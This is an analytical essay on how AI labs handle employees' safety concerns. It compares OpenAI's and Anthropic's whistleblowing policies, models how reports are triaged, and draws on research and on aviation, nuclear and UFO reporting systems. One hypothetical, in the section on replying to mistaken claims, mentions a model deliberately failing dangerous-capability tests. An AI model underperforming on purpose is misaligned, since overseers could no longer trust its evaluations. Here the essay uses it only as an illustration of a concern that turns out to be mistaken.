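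Anthropic's wording is clearer about ridicule. If a colleague makes one cruel joke about the engineer's report in a team meeting, Anthropic has already listed that behaviour. At OpenAI, the engineer would have to argue that one joke was harassment or wait for a pattern, and the colleague might answer that the joke was honest feedback. The testing team must be able to say that the engineer has misunderstood the data, so feedback does need protection. But a colleague can explain the mistake without mocking the engineer, and OpenAI could add a sentence saying so.

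Either policy could plausibly cover a colleague who mocks the engineer on social media, since neither definition seems to depend on where the mockery happens. Enforcement would be harder, because the engineer would have to show that the post was about them and that the colleague wrote it because of the report. A colleague could make fun of "people who panic over every test" without naming the engineer, though everyone on the team may know who is meant. A colleague could also post anonymously or simply like an outsider's joke.

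Neither policy applies to outsiders, who did most of the mocking in Lemoine's case. A lab could decline to join in and tell managers not to share the jokes, but neither company's definition of retaliation requires that.

The rules also largely don't cover jokes about people at other companies. If OpenAI staff had laughed about Lemoine, they would not have been retaliating against anyone who used OpenAI's policy. But such jokes could still make listeners more cautious if Janes and Olson's findings carry over to labs.

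Both companies also protect people who support a report. OpenAI's protection covers anyone who helps a colleague raise a concern or takes part in an investigation. This is valuable when the engineer reports a shortened test, because someone from the testing team may need to confirm what happened and could lose friends by doing so.

An engineer who takes the concern outside the company has much weaker protection. OpenAI lets staff report to regulators, legislators and law enforcement without telling the company first, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The outside authorities it lists are all public bodies, which excludes independent evaluators such as METR. The policy therefore gives little help to an employee whom OpenAI accuses of telling an evaluator too much, as it did in the dismissals of October 2026.

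### Independence, appeals, enforceability and statistics

AIWI has made the most detailed public criticisms of both policies. It is not a neutral observer, because it campaigns for labs to publish their rules and advises employees who are thinking of reporting. However, it set out its standards and consulted specialists in whistleblowing law and governance. It judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it might have made some of these changes anyway.

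In 2024, OpenAI referred concerns about research plans and launches to the teams responsible for them, so the people who cut the test short might have judged the engineer's complaint about it. Compliance now coordinates the review, but still relies on experts who may work closely with that team.

AIWI remains unsure how independent Compliance is of OpenAI's lawyers, human resources department and executives. OpenAI partly answered this in a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, before it revised the policy. It said that the people who handle whistleblowing can investigate reports on their own initiative, including reports about senior managers, and can hire outside experts without approval. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI chose the same answer, the strongest of three options. None of these companies received credit in the institute's 2026 index for an independent audit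 of its whistleblowing system, so their answers are hard to verify. The power to investigate also helps less with safety concerns at OpenAI, because the company does not treat its reviews of them as formal investigations.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer a right of appeal. If Compliance decides that the appropriate managers knew about the shortened test, the engineer has no stated way to ask the board's safety committee to review the decision. OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every concern "to the employee's complete satisfaction", because people can disagree in good faith. That is true, but an appeal would be most useful in those cases, because a second reviewer would occasionally catch a valid warning that the first had dismissed.

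AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce these promises in court. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason, and a policy does not normally override that. Anthropic says that reporting an RSP breach internally is legally protected. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant and said it would try to find out. Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly.

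Because of these gaps, AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before using an internal channel. It cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. However, 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also tried internal channels first. The two groups are not directly comparable, and employers can hardly retaliate against someone they don't know has reported. The figures suggest that internal reporting carries a real risk, but they don't measure how large that risk is at an AI lab, or how many people reported internally and were treated well.

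The companies could help answer this by publishing statistics. In AIWI's scheme, a company reaches level 1 when it publishes its policy and level 2 when it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of retaliation complaints. No AI lab is known to have reached level 2. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and to internal and external reviews. It has informally given METR some information about how often staff use the system but has not published regular figures.

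AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Labs are smaller and more secretive than many of those companies, and in a small lab a detailed breakdown could identify someone. An annual total would carry less risk. Without one, a company "shares only what it wants", as AIWI founder Koch and his co-authors complain.

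Even a good channel doesn't help people who don't know about it. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's procedures and that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. These are anonymous remarks from a few people, but they suggest that publishing a policy helps because an engineer can read it at home without anyone at work wondering why.

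### What other labs have published

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's Code of Conduct tells employees and contract staff where to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation, and Google has other internal policies that outsiders can't read. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind described deadlines more favorable to employees than OpenAI's published policy does for safety concerns. It said the company acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said that if the company misses a deadline, the employee may take the matter higher inside the company or to an outside body.

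An engineer at Google DeepMind who worries about a shortened test might therefore have better rights than one at OpenAI, but outsiders cannot confirm this. In 2026, the institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 out of 10 for timely feedback. AIWI also reports that Google ranked among the bottom three in a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems.

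Meta's harassment policy and code of conduct are public. The code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available only to covered individuals. By mid-2026 Meta was also developing a procedure for reporting AI risks, including breaches of its own safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. Meta is not known to have published this procedure by early December 2026.

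The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written protections reasonable but thinks the company's conduct undermines them, citing its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, and Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. The case is well known, so an engineer at Meta who reads the new procedure will probably know about it.

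xAI has published no policy. It has stated that employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In the 2025 survey, it reported that its internal policy covers violations of the law, set no deadlines for handling reports and listed no specific forms of retaliation. On this account, a shortened safety test would clearly qualify only if it broke the law.

Microsoft is different because it is a large, established company that also develops AI. The Future of Life Institute cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of high transparency about internal whistleblowing systems. But the institute does not score Microsoft, and its praise is too general to show how the company would handle a concern about a model's safety test.

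The Future of Life Institute's scores for whistleblowing policy quality rose for four of the five companies between its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and July 2026. Anthropic went from 4.7 to 5.7 out of 10, Google from 4.9 to 5.6, OpenAI from 4.8 to 5.4, and Meta from 2.2 to 4.7, while xAI stayed at 1.0. Some of the increase may reflect better answers to the institute's questions. Meta did not appear among the survey respondents in 2025, and its score more than doubled once it had replied.

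These scores are worth checking against the policies themselves. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, down from 10, although OpenAI's policy describes how Compliance can communicate with anonymous users of the Integrity Line. Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI despite keeping much of its policy private, because the institute also counts companies' survey answers. The scores can help identify missing protections, but a difference of a few tenths of a point means very little.

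Labs have also responded differently to requests to publish their AI whistleblowing policies. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would. Another company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter for campaigning to have the policies published.

### The two published policies compared

| | OpenAI: safety concern | OpenAI: misconduct | Anthropic: RSP breach |
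|---|---|---|---|
| When a shortened test fits | It could lead to harm | Someone intentionally broke a safety policy | It broke the RSP |
| Who handles the report | Compliance, with subject experts | An investigation team, often Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer or another senior recipient |
| Formal investigation | No | Yes | Yes |
| First reply | No deadline | Within 2 business days (a target) | No known deadline |
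| Later news | Notice when the review ends | Update within 30 days, with exceptions | No known deadline |
| Anonymous route | Integrity Line | Integrity Line | Outside hotline |
| Board's role | Safety committee, if Compliance escalates | Audit Committee, in serious cases | Quarterly reports |
| Honest mistakes | Protected if the belief was reasonable | Protected if the belief was reasonable | Protected if in good faith |
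| Ridicule by colleagues | Retaliation if it amounts to harassment or singling out | Same | Mocking is listed as retaliation |
| Right of appeal | None stated | None stated | None known |
| Published statistics | None | None | None |

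## Sorting valid warnings from mistaken ones

Whoever receives a safety concern at a lab has to decide whether to investigate it, pass it on or close it. This sorting, called triage, can result in a false alarm, where the lab acts on a mistaken report and perhaps delays a release for nothing, or a missed warning, where the lab closes a valid report.

Reviewers can dismiss a valid report or accept a mistaken one. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because some valid reports are vague and badly argued and some mistaken ones include detailed graphs. A reviewer who demands stronger evidence will close more mistaken reports, but also more of the vague valid ones. Better information, such as access to the test logs, can reduce both errors, but it takes time to get.

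### Two reviewers and 200 reports

As an illustration, suppose a lab receives 200 reports, of which 10 are valid. The base rate, the share of all reports that are valid, is 5%. A screener reads every report and passes on 80% of the valid ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. A specialist then examines the reports that were passed on and accepts 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the mistaken ones.

| | Valid | Mistaken | Total |
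|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Passed on by the screener | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Accepted by the specialist | 7.2 | 1.9 | 9.1 |

The lab acts on about nine reports, of which about seven are valid. Its managers would probably be pleased with that record, but the lab misses nearly three of the ten valid warnings. It may learn of them only after harm has happened.

A more lenient screener might forward 95% of the valid reports and 30% of the mistaken ones. The specialist would then examine about 67 reports instead of 27, and would accept 8.6 valid reports and 5.7 mistaken ones. On average, the lab would catch 1.4 more valid warnings, but with 40 extra reviews and four more false alarms. That is worthwhile if the warnings concern serious harm, but not if they concern minor bugs.

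The lab could also recheck closed reports. The screener closed 173 reports, 2 of them valid, so a second reader would have to review about 87 to find one valid warning. The specialist closed about 18, and rechecking those would take about 22 reviews per valid warning. It therefore makes sense to recheck everything the specialist closes and a random sample of what the screener closes. The sample has to be fairly large. A random sample of 20 would miss both valid reports 78% of the time, and the lab might wrongly conclude that the screener closes no valid reports.

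A lab can find missed warnings with less work by allowing appeals, because people who filed a valid report often have good reasons to object when the screener closes it. Suppose half of them appeal, compared with a tenth of those who were mistaken. About 18 people would appeal, and one of them would be right. But someone who felt foolish after the first rejection may not appeal, so the lab still needs the random sample.

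### How many workplace reports hold up

Workplace hotlines have a much higher success rate than the 5% in the example. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports received by 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation confirmed, at least in part, 44% of the allegations on which its investigators reached a conclusion, down from 46% the year before. Rates range from 8% to 83% even with the highest and lowest tenths of organisations excluded.

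If 44% of the 200 reports in the example were valid, the original screener and specialist would miss about 25 of the 88 valid warnings and act on only one mistaken report. Strict reviewing is much harder to justify when many reports are valid.

The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Investigators often cannot question an anonymous reporter, and at the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to follow up. People also tend to report different things anonymously. Only 7% of reports about imminent threats were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 83% of all imminent-threat reports. Of reports about discrimination, 40% were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32% of all discrimination reports. Reports made online were more often anonymous than those made by phone, yet investigators substantiated them slightly more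 often. A lab that gave anonymous reports less attention would risk missing many valid ones.

NAVEX sells hotline software, so it benefits if readers believe hotlines produce useful reports. Its data come from its customers, many of them in retail and health care, and 82% of the reports came from North America. Investigators substantiated 69% of reports about product quality and safety, the category that seems closest to concerns about AI models. But an investigator can often inspect a faulty product, while a concern about a model may be a prediction about how it will behave after release. No AI lab is known to have published a comparable figure.

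A higher substantiation rate, which NAVEX generally treats as a good sign, can be a bad one if employees have stopped reporting anything they are unsure of. In the threshold model, for example, ridicule raised the valid share of reports by deterring people from reporting.

A report marked "unsubstantiated" may still be true. NAVEX reserves the word for reports that prove inaccurate, and it excludes reports closed for "insufficient information" when it calculates the substantiation rate. If investigators confirm 40 of 100 reports, reject 50 and cannot decide about 10, the rate is 44% without the undecided reports and 40% with them. But an investigator who finds no evidence may record that the report was inaccurate, although a witness may have stayed silent or someone may have deleted the logs.

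Investigators substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports. Many of the people who made them may have misread an ordinary management decision, but retaliation is also hard to prove because it depends on a manager's motive. A lab should at least distinguish concerns that the evidence contradicts from those the evidence leaves unresolved.

### When reviewers expect false claims

In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting whistleblowers led to unfounded claims and discouraged investigation. The experiment shows that both effects can be large when some people have a reason to lie.

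The 2018 version of the paper describes a game with 600 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, participants were in groups of four made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule to gain money at the bystander's expense. The employee knew whether this had happened and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, but the prosecutor lost money if the employer was innocent. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee unless the employee had protection.

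Some employees were less productive than an outside replacement, so employers wanted to dismiss them anyway. When any report earned protection, these employees could save their jobs by making a false one.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
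| Productive employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Less productive employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protecting every report, whether true or false, greatly increased the number of both. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. Prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports, and employers misbehaved no less than before.

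Employees in the game knew whether their employer had broken the rule, so they could not make an honest mistake. An engineer with an ambiguous test result could, and would take a serious risk by reporting it under a policy that protects only people whose reports prove correct, which the last column of the table seems to support. In the threshold model, such a policy raises R, what an employee loses by being wrong, just as ridicule does. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the policy either, since real investigations can be slow and can miss misconduct.

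The prosecutors' behaviour probably carries over to labs better than the employees' does. In the example with 200 reports, 19 of the 27 that reach the specialist are mistaken. A specialist who gets used to this might start skimming and accept only 60% of the 8 valid ones, leaving about 5 of the original 10 valid reports. Managers can make this worse by judging reviewers on how many of their investigations confirm a problem, which gives no credit for the useful work of carefully showing that a concern is mistaken.

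### Examining a claim

A lab can avoid some of these errors by using the same procedure for every safety concern, however odd it sounds:

1. Restate the claim so that some result could count against it, and check the wording with the person who made it.
2. Write down what the person observed separately from what they think it means.
3. Ask what the lab would see if the claim were true, and whether it would see the same thing if the claim were false.
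4. Weigh how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.
5. Choose a reviewer who has no stake in the answer, which rules out the team that built the model and anyone whose bonus depends on its release.
6. Record the reasons for the decision and what new evidence would reopen it.

The comparison in step 3 determines how much an observation should change a reviewer's estimate. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain fault, and a strange test result appears in 60% of models with the fault and 10% of models without it. Of 1,000 models, 50 would have the fault, and 30 of those would produce the result. So would 95 of the 950 models without the fault. Seeing the result therefore raises the probability of a fault to 30/125, or 24%. However alarming the result looked, it would raise the probability only to 5.4% if it also appeared in 55% of models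 without the fault.

Severity can justify checking an unlikely claim. A 2% chance of losing 10,000 hours of work to a failure is an expected loss of 200 hours, while a 50% chance of losing 100 hours to a bug is an expected loss of 50. If a check takes 60 hours and would prevent the loss, only the unlikely failure is worth checking. But anyone can make a claim look urgent by describing a large enough disaster, so the reviewer should also ask whether the proposed check could change anyone's mind.

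Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient is a hard case for step 1 because scientists have no agreed test for sentience. A reviewer could still have divided it into three narrower claims: that LaMDA described itself as sentient however people phrased the question, that these descriptions corresponded to something happening inside the network, and that such a correspondence would be evidence of experience. An engineer could have tested the first in an afternoon by telling LaMDA that the conversation was meant to convince people it was not a person. Testing the second would have taken much longer because it requires examining the network, and the third is partly a philosophical question.

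Lemoine saw LaMDA generate text agreeing that it had feelings. It would probably have generated such text whether or not it felt anything, so the transcripts were weak evidence of sentience.

Step 4 is difficult here because nobody knows how to measure the harm to a chatbot that might be able to suffer. But the test of phrasing took so little effort that a lab could run it without settling that question. Lemoine's other warnings, that people could manipulate LaMDA and that it psychoanalysed users, were easier to check and more likely to be right. Handling each warning separately would have kept these under consideration after Google rejected the claim about sentience.

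Neither of the two Google executives who looked into the claim met the standard in step 5, because their company had plans for the technology. According to Lemoine, one of them also held that programs cannot be sentient, so no evidence could matter. This is a respectable philosophical position that some experts hold, but a reviewer who rejects a claim because of it should record that reason instead of saying that the evidence was too weak. Otherwise the next employee may spend months collecting better evidence that could not change the decision.

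Lemoine was therefore probably wrong about LaMDA, but it was fair to ask how a lab should assess such a claim. Butlin, Long and their colleagues made a serious attempt to answer that question when they published their indicators of consciousness a year after his dismissal.

### Investigations that give reporters away

A reviewer who investigates a concern can expose the person who raised it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies this problem with a mathematical model. At a lab, a safety office might rely on an engineer to report problems, while the head of a testing team can threaten to retaliate against the engineer if the office investigates.

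If the office investigates after every report and at no other time, the team head knows from any investigation that someone reported. The threat is then very effective, and the engineer stays silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the office must respond to reports less predictably, so that the team head can't be sure what prompted an investigation.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone on the team makes a report, and the office investigates every report. If it also investigates in 20% of the months without a report, 5 out of every 24 investigations follow a report. A team head who sees an investigation can be only 21% sure that someone reported.

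An office could also blur the connection by ignoring some reports, but that would be reckless when a report concerns serious harm. Random checks are safer, and they may find faults that nobody reported. They are also expensive because they add 19 investigations for every 5 that follow a report, so a lab would probably have to make most of them short audits of test records. Investigators would need to start every audit in the same way, because a team head will guess that a report prompted the audit if they go straight to one suspicious log file.

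The model assumes that the person under investigation is deliberately making threats. At a lab, the team head may be decent while others on the team joke about whoever complained. Random checks would help with that too, since colleagues would have less reason to think anyone had complained.

### Testing a concern before making a report

An engineer who is unsure about a concern may want to find out whether it is reasonable before anyone at work hears about it. AIWI, the whistleblower nonprofit, offers a service for this called Third Opinion. The engineer submits a question anonymously through a secure form, leaving out confidential details. AIWI and the engineer then choose independent experts, and AIWI puts the question to them confidentially and passes on their answers. The engineer does not have to take the matter further. If the answers are worrying, AIWI helps the engineer find legal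 advice.

This can work well for a general technical question. An engineer who suspects that colleagues cut a safety test short could ask how many runs it takes to detect a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. An expert could reply that about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the engineer knows that the team stopped after 300 runs, which give only a 26% chance, the concern looks much stronger.

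But the expert can't say whether such a failure is likely in this model, or whether the team had other evidence that made more runs unnecessary, because the engineer must leave out the information needed to judge. A very specific question may also reveal the lab or project, and some employers might treat even a general question as a breach of confidentiality. The lab learns nothing from the exchange, so it can't fix the problem until someone reports it.

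*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a person could deposit an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only after receiving a matching one. The paper's main example is sexual harassment, where the first accuser often faces disbelief alone. With an escrow, nobody has to go first in public. Depositors also don't know whether anyone else has made an allegation, so a second allegation is less likely to be a copy of the first.

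Ayres and Unkovic extend the idea to whistleblowing and to mere suspicions. An escrow could therefore suit an engineer who is only 20% sure and fears looking foolish, because colleagues would hear of the concern only if someone else reported it too. The main drawback is that some deposits are never matched. Ayres and Unkovic think escrows are most useful where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

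A match is much more likely when more people know about the problem. Suppose each person who notices a problem has a 30% chance of depositing a report. If five people notice it and one has deposited a report, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the other four will too. If only two people notice it, the chance is 30%. A report of a fault that only one engineer has seen will stay in the escrow indefinitely.

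Matching reports is also harder for technical problems than for harassment. An intermediary can easily see that two harassment allegations name the same person. But two engineers might describe the same fault as "odd refusals during testing" and "the model seems to recognise our prompts", and only someone who understands the model would connect them. That person would need confidential material, which a lab is unlikely to give an outside intermediary. An intermediary inside the lab could have access, but employees might not trust it.

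Even matching reports don't prove that a warning is valid, because two engineers who misread the same graph could independently deposit the same mistake. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) also shows, in a theoretical model, that reports from several people can become almost uninformative. When a conviction carries a very heavy punishment, potential accusers become more willing to report if others do, so they act on what they expect others to do as well as on what they know. An escrow hides other people's deposits, but colleagues can still discuss what they plan to report.

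Delay is the most serious problem with using an escrow for safety concerns, since a model may be released while the intermediary waits for a second report. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors report alone at any time. A lab could add a deadline, such as a week before a planned release, when the intermediary asks each depositor whether to forward the report without a match. The lab should keep concerns about immediate or very serious harm out of the escrow.

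### Reports of unidentified objects

Newsweek compared the mockery of Lemoine to the treatment of people who report UFOs. US officials have since tried to make such reports more respectable, because the objects could be foreign drones or endanger aircraft. The opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2024) said that to identify unknown objects in US airspace, the government had to "reduce the stigma and credibility challenges" around them.

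The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the responsible military office, receives reports from the armed forces and, through the aviation regulator, from civilian pilots. Its director gives interviews partly to reduce the stigma of reporting and to explain what information makes a report useful. AARO also has a secure web form for people who say they have first-hand knowledge of secret government programmes on the subject. In the year to May 2025, 262 people used the form, and AARO asked seven of them for an interview. The other 255 submissions were outside the form's purpose.

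Reports of UAP sightings have become much more common. In 2022 the US intelligence director's office said that reporting was increasing, compared with 144 reports over the previous 17 years. AARO's *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) lists 757 reports received in the 13 months to June 2024, though 272 of them described older events. AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which has the latest official figures, records a fall to 319 in the following year. The Debrief's *AARO's Latest UAP Report Finds No Evidence of Exotic Technology* notes that this report came out about three months before the next one was due.

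AARO did not solve most of the 319 new reports. It explained 114, all as ordinary things such as balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft and drones. It archived another 191 because they contained too little data, and picked out nine for further analysis. The year before, it had resolved 292 of 757 reports by the time it published its findings, according to Homeland Security Digital Library's *2024 Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*.

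These figures do not prove that reducing stigma brought in more reports. Congress had required the government to publish annual accounts, a new office was collecting reports, and the subject was in the news, all of which may also have raised the numbers. The later fall also suggests that the totals depend partly on when other agencies hand over their files. AARO says a batch of pilots' reports from the aviation regulator had affected the previous year's data. A pilot reporting a strange light is also in a different position from an engineer reporting an inadequate safety test, because the engineer is often criticising a colleague's work.

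Still, a lab could copy some of AARO's practices. AARO can take a sighting seriously without accepting the witness's explanation. A "UFO" near a military base is worth knowing about even if it turns out to be a drone, just as a user's strange conversation with a chatbot may reveal an ordinary fault. AARO also keeps unresolved reports open. During the year, it began using three-dimensional modelling to recognise sunlight reflecting off satellites, which explained 238 sightings. Since AARO resolved only 114 new reports, at least 124 of those sightings came from older ones.

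## Answering a mistaken claim without silencing the next person

When reviewers properly examine a safety concern and find it mistaken, their reply may affect whether the engineer who raised it reports anything again. In the threshold model, a respectful reply lowers R, the penalty for having been wrong. A reply that describes a serious check can also raise V, because it gives the engineer more reason to think the lab would act on a valid warning.

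### What to tell the engineer and their colleagues

An engineer might report that a model is deliberately failing tests of dangerous abilities, and reviewers might find that a software error cut its answers short. The reviewers could tell the engineer that two people from outside the model's team reran 400 tests, that the failures stopped once the error was fixed, and that they will reopen the concern if the failures return. They should also say who would hear an appeal, and by when.

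With these details, the engineer might notice that the reviewers had tested a newer version of the model. If the lab replied only that it had looked into the matter, that mistake would stay hidden.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, gives employers similar advice. Its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests talking to the employee early to make sure the reviewer understands the concern, sending updates if the review takes longer than expected, and offering an appeal. The NRC also suggests giving employees who stay anonymous a way to get an answer.

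Advice differs on whether to tell colleagues the outcome. The NRC favours feedback to the person who raised the concern "and to other employees as appropriate". Human Resources Online, in advice about rejected employee ideas, says only the review committee and the person who had the idea should see the rejection. Secrecy spares that person embarrassment, but colleagues with the same worry never learn the answer. A lab can often share the technical finding without naming the person who raised the concern.

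| | The engineer | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers checked | Which tests, on which version, and who ran them | The kind of test |
| What they found | Their full reasoning, including any doubts | The software error and how to avoid it |
| What would change the conclusion | The result that would reopen the concern | The same, so that others can look out for it |
| How to object | A named person and a deadline | Where to send further evidence |

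In a team of five, even a neutral notice could reveal who made the report. Reviewers should show the wording to the engineer who made it before publishing, and could publish several findings together so that each is harder to trace. They can't wait to group findings if the same software error may be affecting other tests.

### Evidence on replies and later contributions

The largest measured effect comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Stack Overflow (2019) admitted that its process for closing unsuitable questions had left people feeling "called out" or discouraged from ever asking again, and it later changed its notices to explain rejections better. In *Not Good Enough, but Try Again!*, Aaltonen and Wattal (2025) treated the change as a natural experiment, comparing new users whose first question was rejected before it with those whose first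 question was rejected after it. They estimated that the better notices increased the share who stayed by about 21.7 percentage points.

Other changes on the site around the same time could have affected this estimate. Tone may also have played a part. In Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again?* (2025), Wattal says that being friendlier or more informative can make a difference.

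The extra users who stayed asked more questions, but Aaltonen and Wattal found no evidence that individuals improved. A lab might likewise receive more reports without receiving better ones. The lab in the earlier example turned down about 190 of its 200 reports. If the Stack Overflow result applied there, which is doubtful, about 41 more people would report again. With a base rate of 5%, about two of their reports would be valid. Careful replies to all 190 might take two hours each, or 380 hours a year, and reviewers would also have to read the 41 new reports. That seems worth the time if the two valid reports concern serious harm.

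*Idea Rejected, Tie Formed* studied more than 70,000 organisations that ask the public for ideas. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, 88% of people heard nothing about their first idea, and they were less likely to submit another than people who received even a bare rejection. People were more likely still to submit again if the rejection included an explanation or was written in a style similar to their own. How closely the reply engaged with the idea itself made no difference. However, the companies chose whom to answer, so the people who got replies may already have been more promising contributors.

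A considerate rejection may matter more than a detailed one. In *Voice Resilience*, King (2015) asked 324 students to imagine working for a marketing company and suggest improvements to a campaign. Three to five days later, they received a rejection from their supposed boss. Considerate rejections made students feel safer about speaking up again, though this effect lost statistical significance when King left out control variables such as self-esteem. Detailed rejections did not make students more confident that speaking up would achieve anything. Students who got no reply were less confident that it would than those who got a good explanation, but no less confident than those who got a poor one. In a later paper with two studies, described in *How bosses react influences whether workers speak up* (2019), King again concluded that a leader's response can affect whether employees offer more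 ideas.

Repeated rejection without reasons can quickly discourage people. Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024), in *Voice in the Void*, asked 339 French university students and 315 American retail workers for suggestions on four topics. Participants who learned after every topic that the researchers had rejected their suggestions were less willing to comment on a fifth topic and felt more helpless. Among the retail workers, helplessness averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale for this group, against 2.29 for people whose suggestions the researchers accepted. The study may understate the effect among the students, because many in the rejected group gave up before the end.

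People who received no verdict in that experiment remained about as willing to continue as those whose suggestions were accepted. This seems to contradict the crowdsourcing research, but these participants had waited only minutes and could still hope for acceptance. An engineer who has heard nothing for two months is in a different position. The experiment also did not include rejections with reasons, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have helped.

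The clearest contrary result comes from a real design contest in which Schaarschmidt, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Platform-Based Idea Contests?*, sent contestants explanatory, noncommittal or rude rejections. The wording changed how contestants felt at first, but their later behavior differed little. The two rounds covered only 113 and 87 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

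All of these studies covered only the people who were turned down, not colleagues who saw the reply. They also dealt with ordinary questions and suggestions. An engineer who fears serious harm may persist after a curt answer, or may be much more discouraged by it. It is still sensible to always reply, give reasons and be considerate, since this takes little time and most of the evidence supports it.

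### Honest mistakes and the substitution test

Many hospitals and airlines decide when an error deserves punishment using an approach called "just culture", in which staff who make honest mistakes get support, while reckless or malicious staff can still face discipline. According to NHS England's *A just culture guide*, the health service's earlier method drew on the work of James Reason, an expert on human error.

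The current version is NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025). Managers may use it only after a review of what went wrong has raised concerns about someone's conduct. They begin with the substitution test, in which they consider whether peers with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, the managers return to looking for faults in the system. If not, they check whether the person had proper supervision and the same training as their peers.

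Next they ask whether the task had an accepted and workable procedure. They consider recklessness, neglect or intent to harm only after that, and then illness and mitigating circumstances. If there is evidence of recklessness or malice, they can skip the earlier questions.

Suppose an engineer at a lab opened restricted test logs to investigate a concern. If most of the team regularly opens them, the lab has a problem with access, and punishing only the engineer who reported the concern would look like retaliation. If nobody else would have opened them, managers still need to find out whether anyone had explained the restriction.

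The substitution test works for judging the rule-breaking but not the concern. An engineer who notices a danger that everyone else has missed would fail it, and so would Lemoine, since hundreds of colleagues had used LaMDA without reaching his conclusion. Under the NHS approach, an honest but mistaken belief would not prompt any of these questions, including the one about mental health. The substitution test can also excuse a bad habit that a whole team shares, so managers should fix the habit even when they don't punish anyone.

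### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976, to this crash.

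The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. Pilots can therefore admit a mistake without telling the agency that could punish them. Each report has a strip that identifies the sender. NASA time-stamps the strip, returns it as proof of reporting and normally keeps no copy. Its analysts also remove other identifying details from the report.

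If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can use the strip to avoid a penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

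The FAA can still record that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. Confidentiality also has limits, since NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. AIN (2025) gave an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 safety alerts that month and has issued over 8,150 since the system began, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful for research and training.

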